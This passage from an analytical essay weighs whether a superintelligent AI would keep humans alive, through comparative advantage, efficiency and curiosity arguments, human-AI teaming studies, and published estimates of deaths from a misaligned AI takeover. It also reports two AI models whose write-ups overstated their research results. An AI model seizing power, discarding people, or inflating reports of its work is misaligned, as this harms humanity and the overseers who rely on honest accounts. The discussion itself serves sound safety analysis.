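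Ricardo's argument for trade still holds if AIs greatly outnumber people. According to Deardorff, if one country's workforce grows in the simple model, the other country benefits because its imports become cheaper. Once the larger country makes both goods, further growth brings the other country no additional benefit, but it keeps what it has gained. Extra AIs would hurt people only if building and running them used up things that people needed. The model rules this out because labour is its only input and each country has its own fixed supply.

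In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, an email exchange from March 2024, Steve Newman pressed Smith on why a hypothetical planetary overlord who cares only about material wealth wouldn't discard humanity and put everything into chip factories. The overlord could replace crops with solar panels, use a farm robot to clear the ground for a factory, and build more robots with the materials that keep houses standing. Newman accepted that computing power is scarce at any given moment, but argued that an overlord that thought ahead would invest in making it less scarce.

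In Smith's example, the human doctor adds $200 an hour, and each extra gigaflop adds $2,000. If the resources that support her for an hour could provide more than a tenth of a gigaflop, the overlord gains by using them for computing instead. She keeps her job only if they could provide less, perhaps because chip factories are short of something that farmland and building materials can't supply.

Smith didn't dispute the reasoning. He compared it to a classroom example in which one person owns everything and everyone else starves, and said that the long-run answer depended on technology. When he brought up Rock's Law, Newman replied that the world could always build more factories of the previous generation, and Smith agreed. They settled on four points:

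1. If something naturally limits how many AIs the world can build and run, there should be plenty of work for people.
2. A legal limit, for example on the energy that data centres use, would have the same effect.
3. Governments could instead share out the wealth, perhaps by nationalising natural resources, and then people wouldn't need jobs.
4. Without any of these, many people could become destitute, though this should be avoidable. Smith added that it would happen only if AI could replace every human skill.

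With an AI that answered to nobody, only a natural limit would help, and Newman doesn't expect a serious one.

Computing capacity certainly limits the number of AI workers now. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 was about 10²² operations a second. If an AI worker needed, say, 10¹⁵ operations a second, that would be enough for ten million workers. An AI with so few workers would have good reason to leave a lot of work to people. But if capacity doubled every year, there would be more AI workers than people within ten years.

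Krier told Lermen that he doesn't think comparative advantage alone will make AI development go well. Charles Dillon, in *On comparative advantage and AGI*, thinks Lermen was attacking a position nobody held, and that these disputes are almost always about how capable and cheap AI will become rather than about economics. Smith and Newman, for example, agreed on the economics by the end of their emails and disagreed only about chip factories.

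### Work that isn't worth having for free

Newman's first reply to Smith, *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* (2024), argues that most jobs use up valuable things besides labour, and that a bad worker wastes them, as a toddler making dinner would waste food. This objection would hold even if nobody could build another AI. Few patients would choose a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate, and few firms would let a person drive a delivery van if AI drove much more safely.

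One of Newman's readers defended Smith, arguing that the AIs would all be busy with fusion or curing diseases, so having one drive a van would mean giving up far more valuable work. That is a reason to use a human driver if the alternative is to leave the van parked. But if the driver delivers $200 worth of goods a day and causes an average of $250 a day in crash damage, it is better to leave the van parked, however busy the AIs are.

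Yudkowsky makes a similar point in a parable, *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*. Mr. Humman, a club chess player, loses to an International Master named Mr. Assi and then proposes that they enter competitions as a team, each covering the other's weaknesses. Mr. Assi declines. A team makes only one move at a time, and his own choice would nearly always be better, so Mr. Humman's advice is unlikely to help him in a serious game. The countries in Ricardo's example avoid this problem because they work separately. Mr. Assi is playing three games at once when they meet, so if he ran short of time he could hand one board to Mr. Humman, but he would have to be willing to lose that game.

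People would also need to produce something the AI wanted. Lermen notes that the people in Krier's tool end up making craft goods and furniture and giving therapy to other people, none of which an AI would have much use for. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests two more promising kinds of work, physical tasks and tasks whose results are hard to measure, including checking AI output. But the paper describes both areas as shrinking. As AI systems improve, fewer people know enough to check them, until only a small group of the world's best experts can do it. An AI might well want to keep those experts, but they would be a tiny part of humanity.

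### The trouble of arranging a trade

Ricardo's model of trade between countries leaves out the effort of arranging an exchange. In practice, someone has to find a worker, agree on a price and direct the work, and these transaction costs can be larger than the gain from trade. Newman points out that an AI could finish many jobs in less time than it would take to explain them to a person.

The reader who defended Smith had an answer to this too, which was that the AI's time would be far too expensive to spend on the job. But explaining the job also takes the AI's time. If the AI could do the job in t seconds, and arranging for a person to do it takes d seconds of the AI's attention, then hiring the person frees some of its time only if

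d < t

However valuable an AI's time is, it saves time by delegating a job only if instructing a person is quicker than doing the job itself. Smith's investor gains by hiring a secretary because dictating a letter is quicker than typing it. If he could type the letter in ten seconds and needed a minute to dictate it, he would type it himself, even if his time were worth a million dollars an hour. Smith tells his critics that they can't defeat comparative advantage by naming bigger and bigger numbers. But a large enough increase in the AI's speed at the job would defeat it, unless giving instructions became quicker at the same rate.

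Handing work back and forth can cancel the gain from giving a person the part of a job they do better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models jobs as a series of steps, some of which a person does more cheaply than AI, even after allowing for AI's failures. It proves that the cheapest arrangement can still give such a step to AI because of the steps on either side, however large the person's cost advantage. In an invented example, AI does the first and third steps of a design job, and the second would take a person ten minutes and AI twelve. If the person must first spend five minutes reading AI's work, they would need fifteen minutes in total, so AI should do all three steps. The paper also proves that once AI has taken over a step, improving AI's reliability at that step or the neighbouring ones never returns the step to a person.

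In an extension of Ricardo's trade model that Deardorff describes, two countries don't trade some goods because their production costs are too close to justify the cost of transport. As one country becomes more productive, it stops importing some of the goods it used to buy. An AI that kept improving might likewise stop buying from humans, one product at a time.

A commenter on Lermen's essay thinks that difficulty in coordinating, rather than a difference in power, usually prevents trade. People and mosquitoes would both gain if people supplied stored blood and the mosquitoes stopped biting, but mosquitoes can't agree to such a deal. People can make agreements, but another commenter thinks killing people would still take a superintelligence less time and fewer resources than getting useful thinking out of them.

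People could make themselves much easier to deal with by organising their own work. An AI might offer a fixed amount of electricity for every tonne of copper wire, and leave a town to dig the ore, run the smelter and train the next generation of workers. It would need to weigh and test the wire, but it wouldn't have to explain how to make it, and a single offer could cover years of work by thousands of people. This suits goods that are easy to describe and check, like copper wire, much better than it suits software or medical research. The town would also have to supply the wire for less than it would cost the AI to make its own.

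## The view that people would not be the best means to any goal

A town that sells copper wire to an AI keeps that customer only while the AI has no cheaper way to get wire. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would find a more efficient way than relying on people to get almost anything. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that whatever such an AI wanted, it could get more of it by rearranging the matter and energy that healthy, free people use.

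In terms of the test V − U − D > B, they are saying that B is nearly always the larger side.

### A machine that loves symmetry

Yudkowsky and Soares use symmetry as their example because the word is neutral. "Truth" and "beauty" sound as if they ought to go with kindness, which makes it harder to think clearly about an AI that pursues them.

Suppose AI companies, using current techniques, produce a superintelligence that cares about symmetry. A hopeful person might point out that human bodies have matching left and right sides, and that people manufacture a great many car wheels. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in four steps, each of which grants the hopeful person a little more than the last:

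1. The AI could rearrange a person's atoms into something more symmetrical than a person, and turn the materials of civilisation into factories that make symmetrical objects faster than people do.
2. Perhaps its taste is so peculiar that it ranks human bodies above everything else. The people alive today are still not the most symmetrical people possible, so the AI would do better to clone the most symmetrical one over and over, or to engineer new ones.
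3. Letting those people run around is an expensive way to keep them symmetrical. If a free person used as much energy as 100 people in storage, the AI could have 100 times as many by storing them, much as egg farmers get more eggs for their money from crowded hens.
4. Storage would last only until the AI thought of something better. Start-ups are already trying to make beef without cows, and if that were easy there would be far fewer cows.

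All four steps would have to fail for people now alive to go on living freely because of the AI's love of symmetry. Yudkowsky and Soares don't give probabilities, but if each step had a one-in-ten chance of failing, given that the earlier ones had failed, the chance of all four failing would be one in 10,000.

Whether an AI would keep any human servants at all depends mostly on the first step, which is a claim about engineering and could be wrong for some goals. The second and third steps are about which humans the AI would keep and how they would live, and they hold even if humans are the best means to something. Finding one task at which humans beat every machine would therefore do little for most people now alive.

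### Schmidhuber's simple explanations

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who helped to develop the neural networks that phones used for speech recognition and translation, has a theory of curiosity that seems to give people a better chance. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he says that data is interesting to an observer who is learning to compress it, which means describing it in fewer bits. Newton's law of gravity did this for falling apples, since a physicist who knows the law can replace a long record of their positions with a short formula and a few corrections. Schmidhuber's curious machine would store everything it observed, keep looking for shorter descriptions, and reward itself in proportion to the bits it saved. He writes this as

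I(D, O(t)) ∼ ∂B(D, O(t)) / ∂t

Here I is how interesting the data D is, and B is its beauty to an observer O at time t, which increases as the observer's description of D gets shorter. If a new theory shortens a recording from 1,000,000 bits to 400,000, the machine earns a reward of 600,000, and then nothing more until it improves the theory again. A dark room would not be interesting because there is nothing left to learn, and neither would a screen of random noise, because it has no pattern to find.

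People are complicated without being random, and they keep producing new science and art. In an interview with The Hindu, *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), Schmidhuber predicted that AIs would be "super interested in us and their origins" as long as they didn't understand life and civilisation. He thought they would then become much more interested in each other and emigrate into space, where there is a billion times more sunlight than on Earth. He didn't expect them to exterminate the people they left behind, and pointed out that there are still lots of frogs even though people are much smarter than frogs.

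In *Taking the AI's Perspective*, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a more ambitious version of this hope, in which the AI would see people as useful allies because they make science and art. They agree that paying people to do so is one way to satisfy a drive for simple explanations. But the AI could instead build a device that turns a short "seed" into a long stream of output that looks random, watch the stream, and then reveal the seed. If a 256-bit seed produces a billion bits, the AI can't compress them at all at first. Once it has the seed, it can describe the whole stream with the seed and a short program, saving nearly a billion bits. Then it can start again with another seed. Yudkowsky raised this objection with Schmidhuber during the questions after his talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit.

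This seems a good objection to the reward as Schmidhuber defines it. A designer could rule out puzzles the AI sets for itself, but the AI might then turn to mathematics, which will never run out of theorems and doesn't need a human population. Schmidhuber also says his curious machine would get bored with things that take more effort to compress than others. This is opportunity cost again, although Schmidhuber thought his theory was good news for people. His forecast in The Hindu is consistent with this, since it ends with people safe only because the AIs have gone somewhere else.

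Schmidhuber has made the argument of the first step himself. Yudkowsky and Soares give *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people alive in pods to generate power, as an example of the mistake they have in mind. Schmidhuber called it the stupidest plot ever, because a brain produces about thirty watts and keeping a person alive takes much more.

### xAI's curious, truth-seeking AI

When Elon Musk presented his AI company xAI in July 2023, he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023). He thought an AI trying to understand the universe would favour humanity because a universe with people is more interesting than one without, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars.

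Musk developed the idea in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He doesn't expect people to control something vastly more intelligent than themselves, but he argued that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would want to see what became of humanity. If it eliminated people, it would get a minuscule increase in the number of robots, all identical to the ones it already had, and would lose all the information about how humanity might have developed. Musk described this outcome as a matter of probability, and understanding the universe as the best goal he could think of.

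Musk's argument only requires the AI to find people more interesting than a few more copies of the same robot. That is easier to defend than the claim that people are the most interesting things there could be. Patel objected that the AI could turn people into something more interesting than people, and that it could make a million different kinds of robot. If so, people should be compared with the most interesting thing the AI hasn't yet made, and Musk's argument gets much weaker. It still works if the AI has enough matter to make every interesting thing it thinks of and keep people as well.

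An AI's interest in people could also endanger them. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander notes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that their curiosity usually harms the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or it might dissect a few thousand people and study the rest in simulation. He says scientists have sometimes built colonies of very happy rats, but went back to other experiments once they had learned what happened. The AI might also find different things interesting about people than people do. If fingerprints turned out to be our most unpredictable feature, it might grow a trillion fingers in vats.

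Yudkowsky and Soares suggest replacing the word "truth" with something an AI could measure. An AI that counted true statements could produce random arithmetic equations all day. Even if it preferred the sort of truths people tend to say, keeping people around to talk would be a slow way to collect them.

An AI might not be curious in the human sense. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that an AI can decide what to investigate by estimating the value of information, meaning how much the information would improve its decisions. They imagine a superintelligence that wants tasty cheesecake. It spends a million years and a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then turns all its other galaxies into the best cheesecake it found. People could be well worth studying during those first million years, but afterwards the AI would have no use for them, and it wouldn't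 get bored of making the same cheesecake.

xAI may also be unable to build a truth-seeking AI, even if it wanted to. According to *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, xAI told its model Grok not to avoid well-substantiated politically incorrect claims, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Alexander thinks an AI could pass every test of curiosity in training and still have learned a different goal, such as knowing the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest to achieve by emptying the solar system.

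### Art and second opinions

Yudkowsky and Soares say they often hear that an AI will probably have aesthetic preferences, that humans make art, and that the AI will therefore keep humans to make it. They reply, as they do about symmetry, that an AI that liked certain patterns of sound could compose them itself, and one that liked human music could learn to write it. However, an AI that cared who had made a work, like a collector who wants a Rembrandt and won't accept a perfect copy, would need living artists. That would be a preference about people, which Yudkowsky and Soares exclude from the argument, and an AI with that preference alone might still hold the artists captive.

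The case for human opinions is better, because it doesn't depend on taste. Some people argue that a variety of perspectives improves decisions in many fields, so human advice would stay valuable even to a superintelligence. Statistics gives this some support. Suppose an AI's estimates have a typical error of 1, and a person's estimates of the same things have a typical error of 10. If the errors are independent, the AI can still improve its estimates by giving the person's a small weight, but this reduces the average squared error by only about 1%.

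If Anyone Builds It answers that a superintelligence wanting diverse advice could design a wide range of AI minds, which could differ from each other far more than humans do and would use much less energy. In the same example, averaging the AI's estimate with that of a second, equally accurate AI would reduce the variance by 25% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. If the person's errors had a correlation of just 0.1 with the AI's, the best weight to give the person's estimate would be zero.

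Human opinions would be more useful if AIs all tended to make the same mistakes. This is a reasonable worry about current models, because they learn from much the same text. It is less of a worry about a superintelligence that knew it had this problem and could train new models to avoid it.

### Reasoning backwards

Yudkowsky and Soares think these hopes arise because people start with a future they would like, such as one where AIs keep humans around, and then invent reasons why an AI might want it. They don't consider the many other things the AI could do. *Taking the AI's Perspective* suggests taking the supposed goal, X, and asking how you could get even more of X if you cared about nothing else. You can't predict what a superintelligence would do this way, since it could think of something better still, but you can learn what it wouldn't do.

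They also give an example from biology. Early in the twentieth century, biologists wondered why foxes hadn't evolved to eat fewer rabbits, which would spare the foxes from regular famines. A greedy fox leaves more descendants than a restrained one, even when the population as a whole suffers. In the late 1970s, Michael Wade and his colleagues bred beetles under artificial conditions that favoured groups whose numbers stayed low. Some beetles got worse at laying eggs, some took longer to grow up, and some became cannibals that preferred to eat larvae. Someone hoping for harmony with nature might have expected them to eat less instead.

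The beetle example is a good warning against assuming that a process without human tastes will find a solution that humans like. It is weak evidence about AI, because AI models, unlike natural selection, are trained on millions of human books. Even if wishful thinking explains a belief, the belief may still be true, so the arguments for each hope need their own answers, which Yudkowsky and Soares provide.

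A weaker part of their case is the claim that only a small fraction of the things an AI could do involve a flourishing human civilisation. Only a small fraction of the ways to arrange bricks also make a house, but builders produce houses quite reliably. We can conclude little from the number of possible futures that include people unless we also know what, if anything, steers the AI towards those futures.

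### When the AI would bother to look for something better

Even if people are not the best imaginable means to a goal, that matters only if the AI can find a better one and has the resources to build it. Suppose people bring an AI 40 units of resources a year, and a machine would bring it 60. Searching for a design takes 100 units, and building the machine takes 200 more. If the AI is sure to find a design, the extra 20 units a year make up for the 300 it spent in 15 years. If it has only a one-in-ten chance of finding a design, and builds the machine only when it finds one, the search isn't worth starting unless the AI is planning more than 60 years ahead.

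Yudkowsky and Soares think there would be far fewer cows if humanity were better at rearranging atoms, but say that synthetic meat is hard to make with present technology. An AI about as good at engineering as people are might likewise keep human workers for decades, particularly for physical work, because replacements would be hard to make. A superintelligence would search for replacements faster, and it wouldn't need a separate search for each task, because a single general-purpose robot could replace people at thousands of them. The argument is therefore strong for a very capable AI with a long future, but weak for the first AI that gets the upper hand.

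The AIs discussed so far each wanted only one thing. In *Can the AI be satisfied*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI with many goals, most of them easy to satisfy. A diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface, but hardly anyone on land stockpiles oxygen. Most people would still like to be richer, though, or to see the world improve, and adding limited desires to an unlimited one doesn't limit it. One open-ended goal is enough to give the AI a use for every spare atom. Even an AI that wanted only to paint a certain car red could go on making sure the car was red and building defences in case anyone tried to paint it blue.

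Proponents of this view argue that the more goals an AI has, the likelier it is that at least one is open-ended, meaning it can never be fully satisfied. If an AI has 200 goals, each with an independent 1% chance of being open-ended, there is about an 87% chance that at least one is. But the same arithmetic applies to goals that involve people. If each of the 200 had the same independent 1% chance of being about people in some way, there would be about an 87% chance that the AI cared about them. Whether that kept anyone alive would depend on what the AI wanted and how much of its other goals it would give up to get it.

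An AI that settled for good enough would be an exception, because it would stop looking once it found an adequate option. It might keep people for a long time in jobs they already did adequately, even if machines would do them much better. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such an AI would be safe for long. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they imagine a very lazy person who gets the chance to create a hard-working servant. Building the servant may be the easiest way to get the job done, and the servant might not be lazy. They predict that developers who tried to train laziness into an AI would get a "surface patch" that didn't survive as the AI became more capable. No one has tested this prediction on a superintelligence.

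Competition gives them a firmer reason, because companies want AI that works hard, as *Can we just make it lazy?* points out. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky adds that if OpenAI built an AI that ran off to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would consider it a failure and build another. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* still recommends giving AIs what they want while they can't yet overpower their developers, but warns that AIs vastly more powerful than humanity would remain at high risk of taking control.

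### Do people still add anything to a stronger machine?

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, we should expect people to contribute less and less to a machine's work as it overtakes them. As examples, they say that a human and a chess program together play worse than the program alone, and that doctors who use AI often diagnose patients less accurately than the AI does by itself. They give no figures for either claim.

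Chess used to be the standard example against this view. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Garry Kasparov describes a 2005 online tournament in which players could use any computers they liked. Two American amateurs with three computers won ahead of grandmasters who also used computers, because the amateurs were better at managing the machines.

In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, GPT-4 diagnosed written cases better alone than doctors did with its help. The trial randomly assigned 50 American physicians to use either the usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

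Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding the AI helped when the people were better than it, but adding people made the results worse when the AI was better. Teams did better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions.

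These experiments used older, weaker AI, and they may exaggerate how much people would worsen a stronger AI's results. In many of them, including the trial with doctors, a person made the final decision and could overrule a correct answer. An AI in charge could ignore advice it thought was bad and lose only the effort of asking. People would therefore be worth consulting if they were right often enough when the AI was wrong.

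The machines have since improved a great deal. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study, published that month in *Science*, in which the company's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. These figures don't measure what a physician could add to the AI, but to improve its accuracy, a physician who is right so much less often would have to catch errors that the AI couldn't.

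People and AI are much closer in forecasting. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson reports a statistical tie on the forecasting site Metaculus, on questions from May to August 2026. A team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025, but the bots closed almost all of it by spring 2026 and gained little more over the summer. Combining forecasts works best when the forecasters are equally good and make different mistakes, so people may still be valuable here.

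People are still well ahead of AI in some research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that two AI models failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but didn't fully solve the task.

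Experts have also done important work together with AI. *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (Digg, November 2026) reports that the company's AI agents, guided by human experts, found both weaknesses in this old form of encryption within weeks. The same month, the mathematician Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* described a new proof by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. With a great deal of help from AI, they had shown that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds with no outside force. Neither result shows how far the AI would have got alone. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) had reported that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents found a proof for the case with an outside force in 88 hours. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing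 of the pair's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. An AI that wanted this kind of help would have a reason to keep some mathematicians and cryptographers, perhaps a few thousand, for as long as their suggestions were better than its own.

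## The view that survival would turn on whether AI cares about people

An AI that kept a few thousand mathematicians for their suggestions would still have to decide what to do with everyone else. Their work would fail the test V − U − D > B, so the decision would rest on a different comparison. Let c be the share of its resources that the AI would give up by sparing people, and k the largest share it would be willing to give up to keep them alive. It spares them if

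k > c

An indifferent AI has a k of zero, so it would leave people alone only if sparing them required it to give up nothing, or if getting rid of them took more effort than it was worth. Many writers who agree that people would be useless to a superintelligence disagree about the size of k and c, and so about whether anyone would survive.

### Seventy-seven dollars

Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development, who call themselves effective accelerationists, expect superintelligences to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky's answer, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), starts from a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors that surrounds the Sun and catches all its light. The builders would have to leave a hole in it for Earth to keep its daylight. Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with its own radius r, and at Earth's distance d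 the light has spread over a whole sphere, so the share that Earth receives is

πr² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The same share of the $170 billion that Yudkowsky credits to the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault is $77. Arnault would hardly notice losing $77, but that doesn't lead him to send it to people, and Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to be no more generous with sunlight. Even if Arnault spent $77 on one random thing after another, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them. There are far more possible things to spend $77 on, so he would probably never get to any particular one.

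Yudkowsky agrees that keeping people alive would take very little. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all eight billion of us need about 800 gigawatts. That is roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight reaching Earth, although growing food takes much more because crops store only a small part of the light that falls on them. An AI that wanted people to live could therefore keep them alive even in a much smaller solar system than ours. Arnault could likewise easily spend $77 on a biscuit "if he wanted to", and Yudkowsky thinks the outcome in both cases depends almost entirely on that condition.

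The Arnault comparison is a good answer to anyone who relies on the size of the solar system alone. It is weaker as a forecast, because Arnault has a reason to refuse that an AI might not have. Giving $77 to everyone alive would cost him more than $600 billion. In the discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a LessWrong essay, one participant points out that billionaires and governments turn down many small requests because they couldn't afford to grant all similar ones. Humanity's case would stand out much more, since an AI has only one species of creator.

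### How indifference kills

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a completely indifferent AI could kill everyone without wanting anyone dead. If it built a Dyson sphere around the Sun, Earth would freeze. It could also burn forests and animals for fuel. Soares recalls, without having checked the figure for years, that burning a square metre of living matter yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. The Sun has far more energy than the forests, but the AI could use both, and it would burn the forests if they gave more energy than it took to collect them.

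Waste heat could kill people well before anyone had finished a Dyson sphere. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, while humanity uses about 20. If industry on Earth released as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun, Earth would have to radiate twice as much to stay in balance. Radiation increases with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so the temperature would rise by a factor of about 1.19, or roughly 50°C. If energy use doubled every year from today's level, it would reach that point in less than 13 years.

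An AI could avoid this by expanding more slowly or moving its factories into space, but it might be in a hurry because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies keep passing out of reach. Soares suggests that the extra energy from burning the biosphere might let an AI's probes get to a few more of them.

His last reason is the danger that people would build a rival superintelligence. He thinks an AI would find it easier to take people apart than to monitor them well enough to stop them. The researcher Carl Shulman disagreed in the comments. He argued that even several superintelligent guards for each person would use few resources compared with what it takes to keep the person alive, and that the guards could also run the person's home. The fear of a rival is more plausible for an AI only slightly ahead of humanity, which would also have to worry about missiles and sabotage.

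People could survive alongside indifferent AIs that did all their work in the asteroid belt, but only until one of those AIs had a use for Earth. If several AIs held power and one wanted to expand quickly on Earth, people would survive only if the others stopped it, and indifferent AIs would have no reason to do that for our sake.

### A billionth of the universe

In reply to Soares's post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing people. Sparing people would mainly delay the AI, because it would have to keep Earth habitable while its industry grew, and he guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. If one in five billion of the galaxies within reach moves out of reach each year, a month's delay would lose the AI about one in 60 billion of them. Christiano considered the energy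 in the biosphere negligible by comparison.

If c is that small, a very slight preference for or against people would matter more than the resources. Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. People willingly spend much more than that on the environment, and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He saw no good reason to be confident that an AI would care less than this about the civilisation that made it.

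Even so, Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%. He thought several other causes were likelier than pure indifference:

- **War between AIs.** A lead of a few days might decide which AI got most of the universe. One side might strip the Earth to get that lead, even though AIs as a whole would gain almost nothing from the hurry.
- **A weak AI taking power.** It might carry out threats to make people back down, or be unable to make sure of its position while they were alive.
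- **Goals that conflict with human survival.** An AI might want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre, or be too impatient to wait a month, or simply dislike people.

Soares replied that his post was only about an AI that didn't care about people at all. He doubted that there would be long wars over resources, because he expected a single AI to get far enough ahead to end them quickly. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but he expected it to build an improved imitation of them, which he didn't count as survival. Shulman agreed with nearly all of Christiano's comment. He added that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so predicting near-certain death would be a misleading way to get them to worry about AI if the prediction is false.

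### Would AI be slightly nice?

Christiano and Soares argued about k at greater length in another discussion. Christiano said that humans, the one highly intelligent species we know, devote well over a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want, so it would be striking if AIs devoted less than a trillionth. He also argued that training would do little to remove such a small amount of kindness, because it is hardly any disadvantage, and that a mind with many jumbled preferences has many chances to include a kind one.

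The opposing case is that human kindness was an accident. *Niceness is unnatural*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that niceness depends on many details of how humans work, and that a very different mind would differ in those details and end up with something we wouldn't call niceness. Christiano replied that a long list of causes suggests the opposite. If ten unrelated accidents each made humans a little kinder, other minds would have accidents of their own, and the sum of many small influences tends to vary less than a single large one. AI models also learn from human writing, and developers reward them for treating people well.

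Christiano did think one argument against his view was good. Humans evolved to be kind while they were still fairly stupid, and evolution had little time to change them after they became clever. But developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable, so they could eventually train the kindness out of it. He thought this would happen only if being kind made the AI do worse in training.

Soares was more worried about what form the caring would take. An AI could care about people by granting their wishes, and perhaps only the most careful people would survive having every wish granted. He also doubted that humans would just give a weaker alien species what it wanted, since they would be tempted to teach the aliens about friendship first. Christiano thought this made caring sound much harder than it is. He argued that people who are trying to help someone usually notice if that person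 doesn't want to be killed, and try something else. By the end of the discussion, Soares gave somewhat more weight to the possibility that an AI with random goals would keep existing people and warp them to its taste instead of killing them.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought an AI's kindness might not survive a lot of reflection. He compared it to people's past concern for the wishes of sky gods, which ended when they came to understand the world differently. An AI might likewise decide that "what existing people want" was a confused idea. Christiano didn't think humans would abandon 99% of their kindness if they had time to reflect, and saw no strong reason to assume that AIs would.

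### How many people would die?

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses these considerations to make estimates that he warns are rough. If misaligned AIs seized practically all power, he expects that about half of all people would die, on average, and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%.

| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
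|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | No figure, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |
| AIs that want to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 8% | 4% |

Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, and an 80% chance that a small motivation would be enough to keep people safe from industrial expansion. Multiplying these gives a 68% chance that people would be safe. He raises this to about 75% because the AIs might care a lot or might not want to expand quickly. The motivation could come from the AIs' own preferences or from outside, for example aliens who would pay them to keep people alive.

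A small motivation to keep people alive might fail if the AI was impatient, or if it was racing other AIs and couldn't accept any delay. The AI might also never get around to acting on it, just as people and organisations often neglect tiny priorities that would take little effort but are unrelated to what they are already doing. An AI that did act might choose whichever way of keeping people alive used the fewest resources. Greenblatt thinks that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping people in shelters while the oceans boiled would take less, and running copies of their minds on computers might take only about a trillionth.

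Deaths in the takeover itself have little to do with how few resources it would take to keep people alive afterward. Greenblatt points out that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless. Some readers replied that coup leaders want a population to rule, while an AI with no use for people would lose nothing by killing them. Greenblatt answered that rulers whose income comes from minerals also need very few citizens, and that mass killing can be a poor strategy for an AI that is steadily gaining power, since it might provoke a stronger response.

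Under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt originally gave a 50% chance that a misaligned takeover would kill more than 99% of people, but he later lowered it to about 20%. One reader of the Redwood Research notes was much more pessimistic, putting the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%, most of it from possible trade with aliens. Another critic thinks Greenblatt gives too much weight to outcomes in which about half of humanity dies. This critic argues that people would fight back as the oceans warmed, and that little would protect the survivors once their armies, hospitals and power grids had failed.

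The most serious objection is to the step from caring slightly to spending slightly. In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a reader imagines valuing peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05. Someone with those tastes wouldn't spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples. They would buy only peaches. An AI might think about galaxies in the same way. If it values each galaxy at 1 and the survival of humanity at w, and N galaxies are within reach, it spares people only if

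w > c × N

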